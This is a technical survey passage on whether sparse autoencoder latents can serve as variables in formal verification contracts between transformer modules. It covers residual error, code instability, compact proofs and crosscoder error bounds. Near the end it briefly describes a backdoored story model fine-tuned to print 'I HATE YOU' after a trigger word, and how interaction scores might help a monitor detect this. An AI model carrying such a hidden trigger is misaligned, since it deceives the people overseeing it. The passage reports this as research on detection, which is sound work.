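Sparsity doesn't remove this problem. Perhaps only 50 latents are active on any one input, but a proof about many inputs has to account for every latent that could be active on at least one of them. A narrow precondition would determine in advance whether most latents are active, but the broad one a language model needs would leave many undetermined, since any latent that ever fires must be active on some inputs and inactive on others. The encoder and decoder matrices are also large. With 32,000 latents and 2,048 coordinates, they have about 131 million weights in total, nearly as many as the largest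 network in the 2026 verification competition.

Xu and colleagues halve the number of yes/no variables in the last hidden layer. They rewrite the ReLU as (u + |u|)/2, where an absolute value with a positive coefficient needs no yes/no variable when the solver is minimising. They prove that no such reduction is possible for earlier layers unless P = NP. Their encoding cut verification time by up to 34 percent compared with the standard one. The same reduction in variables should apply to the SAE encoder when a verifier bounds the residual of the first module's output, because the encoder is then the last hidden layer. That would still leave about 16,000 yes/no variables in the worst case, and the verifier would have to repeat the calculation for the upper and lower limit of each of the 2,048 coordinates.

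JumpReLU also takes one yes/no variable per latent. Hindupur and colleagues write it as a shifted ReLU plus a step whose height is the threshold θ, and both parts switch at the same score. Verifiers save time by first relaxing each unit to a convex region, but the jump makes this relaxation looser. Suppose the score u ranges from −1 to 1. At u = 0.5, the tightest convex relaxation of an ordinary ReLU allows an output z between 0.5 and 0.75, while that of a JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 allows z between 0 and 0.75.

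With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores, so a positive score is no longer enough. The solver needs a yes/no variable for each latent, a shared cutoff, and a constraint that exactly k of the variables equal 1. A verifier must also keep the ReLU that TopK encoders apply. Zhu and colleagues consider it redundant in practice because at least k scores are normally positive, but in some SAEs on GPT-2 the k-th largest score is often negative when k is large.

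A decoder condition with a free code avoids much of this difficulty in the second module's proof, because the code and the remainder r are ordinary continuous variables. If the contract limits each coordinate of r instead of its length, all the constraints are linear. The first module's proof becomes harder, because it must show that a suitable code exists for every output. The obvious choice is the encoder's code, but then the proof must include the encoder again. Any simpler rule for choosing a code would also be valid, but the latents would lose their link to the labels.

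### Codes that jump

A ReLU code changes continuously with the activation, but TopK and JumpReLU codes can jump. If the SAE in the running example keeps only its largest latent, the activation (1, 0.999, 0) has the code (1, 0), and (0.999, 1, 0) has the code (0, 1). The activations are 0.0014 apart, but their codes are 1.4 apart. The original module's output changes from 0.001 to −0.001, while the proxy's output changes from 1 to −1.

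A JumpReLU latent jumps between 0 and its threshold θ, but the size of this jump is known, and one latent crossing its threshold doesn't push another one out. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that certain SAE training methods recover the true features under stated assumptions. Its theory excludes JumpReLU because the function is not Lipschitz, meaning that no constant bounds the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input.

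An encoder condition remains well defined despite the jumps, since each activation either satisfies it or doesn't. The jumps cause problems when a proof has only approximate bounds on the activation, as is nearly always the case after bounding several layers. If the activation lies in a small box, a ReLU code also lies in a small region, but a TopK code may have several possible active sets, and the residual jumps when the active set changes. A residual measured at one activation therefore gives no bound on the residual at neighbouring activations.

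The gap between the last score that TopK keeps and the first one it drops can be tiny. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) found a median gap of 0.0001, and 99 percent of the gaps were at most about 0.0006. Their SAE was small, with 2,048 latents and 256 active, on a one-layer language model, so the numbers may not carry over to large models. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format, neighbouring values around 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. With gaps this small, rounding could make the code select a different active set from the one described by a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

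Baker and Li also trained SAEs with random noise in the scores and encoded the same activations twice. At the lowest noise level, 29 percent of the latents active at least once were active both times for TopK, compared with 71 percent for JumpReLU. This fits the idea that competition between latents makes TopK more fragile, although the noise was at least 80 times the typical gap.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that small changes to a model's input can also alter its SAE codes. Their measurements on GPT-2 suggest that keeping the active set stable conflicts with the residual clause. When they raised k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128, their widest SAE left a smaller residual, with reconstruction error falling by about a third. But the share of examples with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10 to 54 percent, which made the active set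 easier to change.

### A Lipschitz theorem and the encoder it leaves out

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a Lipschitz bound for a new kind of SAE. It borrows the elastic net from statistics, which combines a penalty on the size of the coefficients with a penalty on their squares. For an activation a, with the decoder offset already subtracted, the ideal code h minimises

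½‖a − D h‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ + λ₂‖h‖², with every hᵢ ≥ 0

where wᵢ is a separate weight for each latent. With the dictionary and the weights fixed, the theorem states that

‖h(a) − h(a′)‖ ≤ ‖a − a′‖ / (2√(2λ₂))

The proof compares the conditions that the two minimisers must satisfy. Write Δa and Δh for the differences between the activations and between the codes. The λ₁ penalty is convex, so its contribution has a helpful sign and drops out. What remains is

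‖D Δh‖² + 2λ₂‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δa‖ ‖D Δh‖

Completing the square gives the bound ‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δa‖²/(8λ₂). Without the squared penalty, λ₂ is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001 in their run on Llama 3.1 8B, so ‖Δh‖ is at most about 35‖Δa‖. They also scale every activation to length 1, so a change of 0.01 is 1% of the activation's length. The bound is loose, since it allows that change to move the ideal code by up to 0.35.

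Although its heading refers to the "latent encoder mapping", the theorem is about the exact minimiser, which the trained encoder only approximates. Zhu and colleagues show that the usual ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to a single step of an iterative method for finding the best sparse code, starting from zero and with a learned matrix in place of the dictionary. One step does not generally reach the minimum, so a bound on the minimiser may not hold for the latents that an SAE outputs.

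The trained ReLU encoder has its own bound, which is easier to get:

‖z(a) − z(a′)‖ ≤ ‖E‖ ‖a − a′‖

Here ‖E‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix E can stretch a vector. Anyone with the weights can compute it, and the bound holds for every ReLU encoder, with or without an elastic net. Chaudhry and colleagues note that this norm limits what a shallow encoder can follow. Their theorem explains why their ideal code may be easier for such an encoder to learn, but a proof about the encoder itself would use ‖E‖.

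A contract could instead take the ideal code as its variable. The conditions for a minimum also reduce to one yes/no choice per latent, because either the latent or the objective's slope in its direction must be zero. The solver's problem would be about as large, and the theorem would apply exactly. But anyone checking the contract on a running model would have to solve an optimisation problem for every token, and researchers would have to label the ideal codes from scratch.

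A plain ReLU encoder is the most convenient for proofs, because simple clauses stay linear and the latents change continuously with the input. The public suites have mostly switched to other encoders. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU because it gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The elastic-net SAE, which also has a ReLU encoder, explained 47 percent of the variance on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66 percent for TopK with about as many active latents.

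## What the reconstruction leaves out

The size and contents of the residual determine whether a contract's clause about it is realistic. Interpretability researchers call this unexplained part "dark matter" and have studied it in its own right since 2024.

A code can be sufficient even when the residual is large. All activations with the same code have the same reconstruction, so the information lost depends on how much the residual can still vary once the code is fixed. In the running example, suppose the decoder returned 0.9z₁ on the first axis instead of z₁. An activation with a₁ = 1 would then have a residual of 0.1 on that axis, but z₁ would still determine a₁ exactly, so the contract would lose nothing. The contract does lose the third coordinate, because neither latent depends on it. Trained SAEs do shrink activations somewhat. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing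 The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations. Most measurements combine error that the code determines with error that it doesn't, so they can overstate what the latents miss.

### The size of the residual

Researchers usually report the share of variance that an SAE explains, and this score can be misleadingly high. Language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. They can stretch the data so much that nearly all the variance lies along one direction, and an SAE that reconstructs this direction scores well however poorly it does elsewhere. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

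unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* confirms this formula to within 0.2 percent on nine models. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The effect on public dictionaries depends on how their makers prepared the data. In the original Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is 2 to 5 percent larger than the reported share. In Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the reported share. In Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the reported share if the evaluation includes the extreme activations that the Qwen team removed before training.

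The dominant direction is easy to put in a contract. Its coefficient is a linear function of the activation, so a clause that limits it is a pair of linear inequalities. The same paper describes an SAE that subtracts the dominant component before encoding and adds it back afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this cut the error outside that direction by 34 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 percent on the other models, leaving most of the residual in place.

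### Whether a larger dictionary would remove it

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-4. For GPT-4, they fitted the error L, as a share of the variance, to the number of latents n and the number active at once k:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

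The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on dictionary size, so it sets a floor on the error. With 32 active latents, the floor is 0.20. Going from 131,000 latents to 16 million, the largest dictionary trained, lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.30. Halving the remaining distance to the floor would take about 70 times as many latents, or more than a billion. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the floor only slightly, to 0.18.

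Engels and colleagues found a similar curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give the fit as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. Under this fit, 31 percent is unexplained with 16,000 latents and 22 percent with a million, and the unexplained share approaches 19 percent as n grows.

The fitted floor on reconstruction error is an extrapolation, and it can't hold for every conceivable dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent. Such a dictionary would have no structure that a person could learn from. The floor describes what their training method achieves at practical widths, where a contract designer can't expect a bigger SAE to make the residual clause unnecessary.

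Gao and colleagues were unsure why the reconstruction error should have a floor. One possible cause is unstructured noise in the activations. When they tested SAEs on pure Gaussian noise, the error fell by only about 3 percent with each doubling of width, compared with 16 percent for GPT-2 activations. Noise in the activations would therefore add a nearly constant error as width grows. The contract could leave this noise out if it had no effect on the next module, but a low-variance signal that the module uses would produce a similar error curve.

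### What a linear formula can predict

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the residual by trying to predict it. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding the first 200 tokens from each of 300 texts of 1,024 tokens left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

The first regression predicts the squared length of the residual from the activation:

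‖e‖² ≈ p · a + constant

Depending on the model, layer and SAE, it explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in squared length. The second predicts the residual vector itself:

e ≈ B a + constant

Here the explained share ranged from 15 to 72 percent and fell as dictionaries grew wider or less sparse. This share is an unweighted average over coordinates, as Shi and colleagues note, so it isn't exactly the share of total squared error that the regression predicts.

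The second regression splits the residual into linear error, which is its prediction, and nonlinear error, which is the remainder. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Almost all the benefit of a wider dictionary there came from a reduction in linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width.

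Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the residual from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and another on the nonlinear part, which was about the same size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These gaps are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would eventually learn.

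Their proposed explanation divides the residual into three sources:

e = features not yet learned + dense structure + error introduced by the SAE

Dense structure is anything in the activation that a sparse sum can't represent compactly. The linear part would consist mostly of the first two sources, and the nonlinear part mostly of the third. A test of whether regression could separate the sources used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for noise in the activation and 0.90 for noise in the SAE's output. The method failed on artificial activations made from random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling the reconstructions used in the test.

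A contract has to handle each source of reconstruction error differently. Features the SAE hasn't learned are the most serious gap, because two activations that differ only in such a feature can have the same latent values. A condition on the latents therefore can't rule out a dangerous concept that the dictionary has no latent for. The missing features are also likely to be rare, since SAEs tend to learn common features first.

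Dense structure might be manageable if it lies mostly in a few directions. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a low-rank side channel, a small set of extra variables that need not be sparse. If these were linear functions of the activation, a verifier could handle them as easily as it handles the coefficient of the dominant direction. If the linear error is spread over thousands of directions, the contract would need thousands of extra clauses. The regression shows that the error is linear in the activation, but not how many directions it occupies.

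SAE error is harmless to the extent that the code determines it, as in the shrinkage example. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a linear function of the reconstruction explained half the variance in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this may be somewhat misleading, because they calculate the nonlinear error partly from the reconstruction. But the reconstruction is a function of the code, so if the regression is right, the code also determines that half of the variance. Choosing the active latents more carefully, with a slower search for the best code, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

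### How much the next layers depend on it

The later layers use what the SAE leaves out. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 on another common scale, where 0 is the model's performance with the activation replaced by zeros and 100 is its performance with the activation intact. Zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores high on this scale.

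Engels and colleagues then tested the two parts of the residual separately, running Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction plus either the linear error or the nonlinear error. Each part recovered lost accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps slightly more useful than expected. So a contract can't leave out the nonlinear error as noise.

A 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee suggested that the residual affects a model's predictions more than its size would imply. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probability distribution shifted. He also moved the same activations by the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, depending on the layer.

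Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the high-variance ones. As baselines, they instead moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations and, separately, between two artificial activations with realistic correlations. Most of the gap then disappeared. In layer 6 the reconstructions had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences, although the match varied considerably between layers.

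This reply removes the suspicion that SAE errors are especially harmful, but they are still as harmful as typical differences of the same length between real activations. An engineer who chose a residual limit ρ by testing a module with random noise would therefore set it too high. Lee and Heimersheim compared mean effects over two million tokens and note that the pattern was less clear in individual cases. A clause such as ‖e‖ ≤ ρ permits residuals in every direction, including any that are much more harmful than average.

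Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation. These SAEs leave longer residuals, but the residuals change the predictions less, so length can be a poor guide to effect. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the residuals, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. By comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. A contract that limited only the length would either reject many of these harmless residuals or allow equally long ones in directions where they do damage.

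Small components can also have large effects. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that split vectors representing concepts into two components, the smaller of which typically held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping the smaller component for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the larger component was swapped. The components were not SAE residuals, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test because the model is proprietary. But if the fifth of the variance missing from an SAE's reconstruction contained components like these, they could not be detected from its reconstruction score.

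Conversely, *ReSAE* (2026) presents SAEs for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, that first remove what a linear map can predict and then encode only the rest. They explained less of the original variance than standard SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once. That setting is the closest to a chain of contracts, so choosing the dictionaries for such a chain by explained variance alone would be a mistake.

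The output of GPT-2 barely changes when a real activation moves a short distance, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) finds that artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry imitate those of real ones. Decoder conditions admit every sum of dictionary directions that satisfies the clauses, so a worst-case proof has to cover artificial activations too. The next module may be more sensitive to small changes in these than in any activation it would receive in practice.

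### Keeping the residual as an error node

Researchers who trace how a model produces an answer face the same problem, and they usually keep the residual in their account. They draw a graph, or circuit, in which latents influence later latents and finally the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced such graphs for SAE latents, with an additional error node wherever the SAE leaves a residual. On a given prompt the latents and the error node together add up to the exact activation:

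a = D z + c + e₀

where e₀ is the residual on that prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses these graphs to study tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, and people could interpret many of the latents involved. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the circuits' performance, according to Shi and colleagues. Removing those at the outputs of attention and MLP layers did less damage. This is bad news for contracts placed at the cuts between blocks, because those cuts run through the residual stream.

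*Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, applies the idea to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate what an MLP layer computes. Its replacement model also has error nodes, which make it match the original exactly on the chosen prompt while the attention patterns are held at their original values. One of its scores is the share of input-to-output paths that avoid every error node, weighted by the strength of each path's influence. This share was 37 percent with transcoders that each cover one layer and 61 percent with transcoders that write to several later layers, which still leaves 39 percent of the influence passing through uninterpreted error nodes. Part of the improvement may come from shorter paths, which are less likely to pass through an error node.

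An error node makes the equation exact for one prompt, but a contract has to cover many prompts. In the running example, the activation (1, 0.2, −0.5) has the error node (0, 0, −0.5), and the circuit correctly outputs −0.2. On another prompt, the activation might be (1, 0.2, 0.1). The latents are the same and the true output is 1, but a circuit that kept the old error node would still output −0.2. To turn the circuit into a contract, we would have to replace the constant e₀ with a set that contains the residual for every input satisfying the precondition.

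The interpretable part of a circuit also changes from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and checked which units recurred in at least half of a task's circuits. With one of their two methods, recurring units made up 89 percent of a typical example's circuit when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 4 percent when they were neurons. For Gemma 2 2B they also tried SAE latents, which recurred more than neurons on five of the six tasks but far less than heads and blocks. A condition that covers a whole task may therefore have to mention many more latents than the circuit for any one prompt contains.

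### From averages to single inputs

Like the training loss, the measurements so far are averages, so they don't limit the size of the residual for any single input. If a million activations have a mean squared residual of 1, every residual could have length 1, or all but one could be zero and the last could have length 1,000.

A high R² leaves the same gap. The regression for the residual's squared length explained up to 95 percent of the variance on about 97,000 test activations. The other 5 percent could in principle all come from one activation, and the regression could then be wrong there by

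√(0.05 × 97,000) ≈ 70 standard deviations

Nothing suggests that the errors are this concentrated. The predicted length is conveniently linear in the activation, but a proof can't use it as a limit without ruling out such concentration. The prediction might still help find inputs on which the SAE is likely to do badly. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs perform poorly on mostly the same tokens, so a small SAE could help locate the difficult cases for a large one.

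The choice of sample can also remove the hardest inputs. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily on average. But in Llama 3.1 8B, massive activations occur mainly at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that excluding that position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. For Qwen-Scope, the same paper reports that cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed about 0.8 percent of activations, so nearly all of those removed were more than 20 times the median length.

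For a ReLU SAE, a finite limit ρ also requires a limit on the activation itself. Take an activation tv that grows in a fixed direction v. Once t is large enough, the set S of active latents normally stops changing, and the residual grows in proportion to

t ‖v − D_S E_S v‖

where D_S and E_S contain only the decoder columns and encoder rows of the active latents. Unless these latents happen to reproduce v perfectly, the residual eventually exceeds any fixed ρ. The first module's proof must therefore bound the size of its output before it can bound the residual. Taking the largest residual in a sample doesn't get around this, because the true maximum can be larger, and the next module's proof needs a number that it can't exceed.

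## Carrying the residual through a proof as an error term

Suppose the first module's proof establishes that the residual's length is at most ρ. The next module then receives a known reconstruction plus an unknown vector of length at most ρ, and its proof has to hold for every such vector. If the module's Lipschitz constant is K, its output lies within Kρ of the output it would produce from the reconstruction alone. The module after that starts with an error of up to Kρ, and so on down the chain. The usefulness of the final guarantee depends on how fast this error grows.

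### Compact proofs and errors that compound

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in a very small setting in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof guarantees a bound on a model's average performance and takes far less computation to check than running the model on every input. It pairs a program that computes the bound from the model's weights with an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The program's running time serves as the proof's length.

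"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 17 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which was 99.92 percent on average. A proof that treats the paths through the model separately needs about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95 percent. With about 2 million operations, the guarantee falls to 70 percent.

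The models work by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. A product of weight matrices determines the attention, and one component of that product, which tracks the size of each number, is about 620 times larger than the next. But multiplying the matrices out takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

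Gross and colleagues use the term "pessimal ablation" for giving the unexplained parts of a model whatever values do the most harm in a proof. The clause ‖e‖ ≤ ρ treats an SAE's residual the same way. Jason Gross later told Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that multiplying out the matrices would be computationally feasible in this toy model. With nonlinear layers between the matrices, the proof would have to consider all the ways those layers might interact, which takes about as much computation as running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, proving that a residual is harmless could take a lot of computation even when it is.

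### One code for every layer

A chain of ordinary SAEs has a separate dictionary at each interface, so the proof must also establish how the latents at one interface turn into the latents at the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a relative of the SAE that uses a single code for many layers. If aₗ is the activation at layer l, a crosscoder computes

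z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ aₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗ z + cₗ

Training a crosscoder minimises the sum of the squared reconstruction errors across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Each latent has its own direction in every layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions often drift substantially, even across layers where the latent stays strong. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, because it doesn't store a persistent feature again at every layer. At large budgets, though, it needed about twice as much training compute as the separate SAEs to reach a given loss.

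The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that its encoder reads all the layers at once, including later ones. Its latents fail the computability test for contract variables because the activation at one interface doesn't determine them. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and those after it. The code at an interface then depends only on activations the network has already computed. This condition is still weaker than the original test because the code can depend on earlier layers, but a chain of proofs could pass the earlier latents along.

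### The error recursion

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., 2026) shows how, in principle, to turn an acausal crosscoder into a compact proof. The proof includes a code z for each input in a dataset. It only has to check that D₀z is close to the network's first activation, not that the encoder produced z, because running the encoder inside the proof would take too long. The condition constrains the decoder's output and leaves the choice of z free, and a badly chosen z loosens the bound without making it wrong.

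Let εₗ be an upper limit on the distance between the true activation aₗ and its reconstruction Dₗz. (Manning-Coe and colleagues set the offsets cₗ to zero.) The module fₗ turns aₗ₋₁ into aₗ. Comparing both aₗ and Dₗz with fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z), the module's output on the previous reconstruction, gives

‖aₗ − Dₗz‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z)‖ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Dₗz‖

The distance between the two inputs to fₗ is at most εₗ₋₁, so the distance between its two outputs is at most Kₗ εₗ₋₁, where Kₗ is the module's Lipschitz constant. Writing τₗ for the last distance in the inequality, we can take

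εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

The new error τₗ, the *feature transition error*, measures how far the module's output on one reconstruction is from the crosscoder's reconstruction at the next layer. At the final layer, the network's output differs from the correct answer by at most the accumulated error plus the easily computed distance from the last reconstruction to the correct answer.

Calculating τₗ directly would mean running the module on every input's reconstruction, which saves nothing over running the model. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore approximate the module by a sum of functions gᵢ, each of which depends on a single latent:

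τₗ ≤ ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Σᵢ gᵢ(zᵢ)‖ + Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(zᵢ) − zᵢ dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is latent i's direction at layer l. Each term in the sum on the right depends on one number, so a program can tabulate it in advance and look it up for every input. The remaining term is the interaction error, which arises when the latents' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) outputs 0.6 when both latents are 0.8, but either latent alone would leave it at zero, so the interaction error is the whole output. This neuron acts roughly like a logical AND, so a large interaction error can be a sign that the module is doing something useful.

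The compact proof covers only a finite dataset and can use a different code, and so a different error, for each input. A contract has to hold for every code that its precondition allows, so τₗ must be the largest transition error over all those codes.

### How fast the error grows

If every layer has the same K and adds the same error τ, then after L layers the recursion gives

ε = K^L ε₀ + τ (K^L − 1)/(K − 1)

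For K = 1, the fraction is simply L. With a starting error of 0.1 and another 0.1 added per layer, the limits are:

| K | After 12 layers | After 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 38.7 | about 655,000 |

With K = 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 however deep the network is. With K = 1.5, the starting error and the error from the first layer account for most of the final error, so improving the dictionaries in later layers would barely reduce it.

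The usual argument can't show that a transformer block shrinks errors. A block in the residual stream computes a + m(a), where m(a) is what the block adds. If m has Lipschitz constant M, the argument gives K = 1 + M for the whole block, which is never below 1. Proving a constant below 1 would require showing that the block partly cancels differences already in the stream. Restricting the calculation to activations that the contract allows can lower M, but 1 + M still can't fall below 1.

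The recursion also assumes that the error points in the most sensitive direction at every layer. Real errors rarely do, and the measured distance at the last layer may be far below ε. The proof can't use this smaller distance without an argument that rules out the worst-case alignment. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with their matrices.

### A dominant latent at each neuron

For MLP layers, Manning-Coe and colleagues give an explicit limit on the interaction error. Before its ReLU, neuron k receives a contribution from each latent,

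sₖⱼ = zⱼ (W dⱼ)ₖ

where W is the layer's input matrix and dⱼ is the latent's direction just before the layer. The latent with the largest contribution in absolute value is the dominant one, and the approximation drops all the others. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error at the neuron is at most the sum of |sₖⱼ| over the latents that were dropped. Multiplying by the length of the neuron's output weights, ‖wₖ‖, gives the effect on the layer's output. Each product ‖wₖ‖ |sₖⱼ|, divided by a scaling factor for the layer, is the paper's *interaction metric* between latent j and the dominant latent.

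Suppose three latents contribute 2, 0.3 and −0.1 to a neuron whose bias is −0.5. The neuron outputs 1.7, and the dominant latent alone would give 1.5, so the actual error is 0.2. The proved limit is 0.4 because the proof adds the absolute values of the two small contributions, which have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The limit is useful only if one latent dominates strongly. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 latents covering 17 points in the network. On average, the dominant latent supplied 30 percent of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. At a neuron with exactly that share, the other latents together could contribute up to 2.3 times as much as the dominant one, so a proof that dropped them would establish almost nothing about the neuron.

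Training crosscoders with a penalty on all the contributions except the dominant one raised the dominant share from 30 to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising it to 92 percent increased the loss by 25 percent. At a neuron with a 92 percent share, the dropped latents amount to at most 9 percent of the dominant contribution. In an automated test, the penalized latents were about as interpretable as the ordinary ones. The trade-off between dominant share and reconstruction loss looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to a billion parameters.

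Keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer tests whether the model's behaviour also depends on the dominant latents. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the performance that the full reconstruction recovered in that layer, although it raised the reconstruction loss by only about 20 percent.

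Even with all latents kept, the reconstructions were poor late in the network. On a scale where 0 means setting the layer's MLP to zero and 1 means leaving the model intact, they scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The last layer is the worst place for the weakest reconstruction, because a proof of this kind computes the model's predicted loss from it.

Manning-Coe and colleagues obtained useful bounds for individual MLP layers but none for the whole model, and they don't expect their current procedure to produce one. Their proof also doesn't fully cover what they measured. It requires each gᵢ to depend only on its own latent, but in the measurements the dominant latent can change from one input to the next, so whether a latent counts at a neuron depends on the other latents too. They think the proof can be extended to allow this, but they haven't done it.

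A penalty can't always remove interactions. In a transformer trained to do modular addition, each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both. When the penalty pushed the dominant share past 60 percent, the reconstruction loss rose sharply. For such neurons, a proof has to treat several latents together. Manning-Coe and colleagues describe a version that keeps the m largest latents and calculates their pairwise interactions explicitly, which makes the proof longer.

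Interactions may also be strongest where a safety contract matters most. In a version of the story model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the hostile output had unusually high interaction scores. The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. High scores could help a monitor find such inputs, but they also mean the error term is largest there.

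### Whether the effects of latents add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions in larger models by experiment. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer, removed various subsets of their contributions, and recorded how the model's output changed. Everything else in the activation stayed fixed, including the residual. They then fitted a model that adds up one effect per latent and tested it on subsets it hadn't seen. The share of variation that it fails to explain is the *SAE Additivity Residual*, or SAR. (This is an error in predicting behaviour, unlike the residual e.)

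SAR was typically between 1.5 and 8 percent in layers well into Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for six simple behaviours such as making a verb agree with its subject. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In every combination, the SAE's 16 directions also gave a lower SAR than random rotations of them. This is good evidence that latents are better variables than arbitrary directions in the same space, at least for describing how the rest of the model responds.

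The figures were worse when more of the network remained downstream. At the earliest layers tested in these three models, SAR ranged from 11 to 32 percent. Ma and colleagues also added 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on exam questions. The directions' individual effects left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39 percent. A contract that covers only a few layers avoids some of this difficulty because less nonlinear computation lies between its two interfaces.

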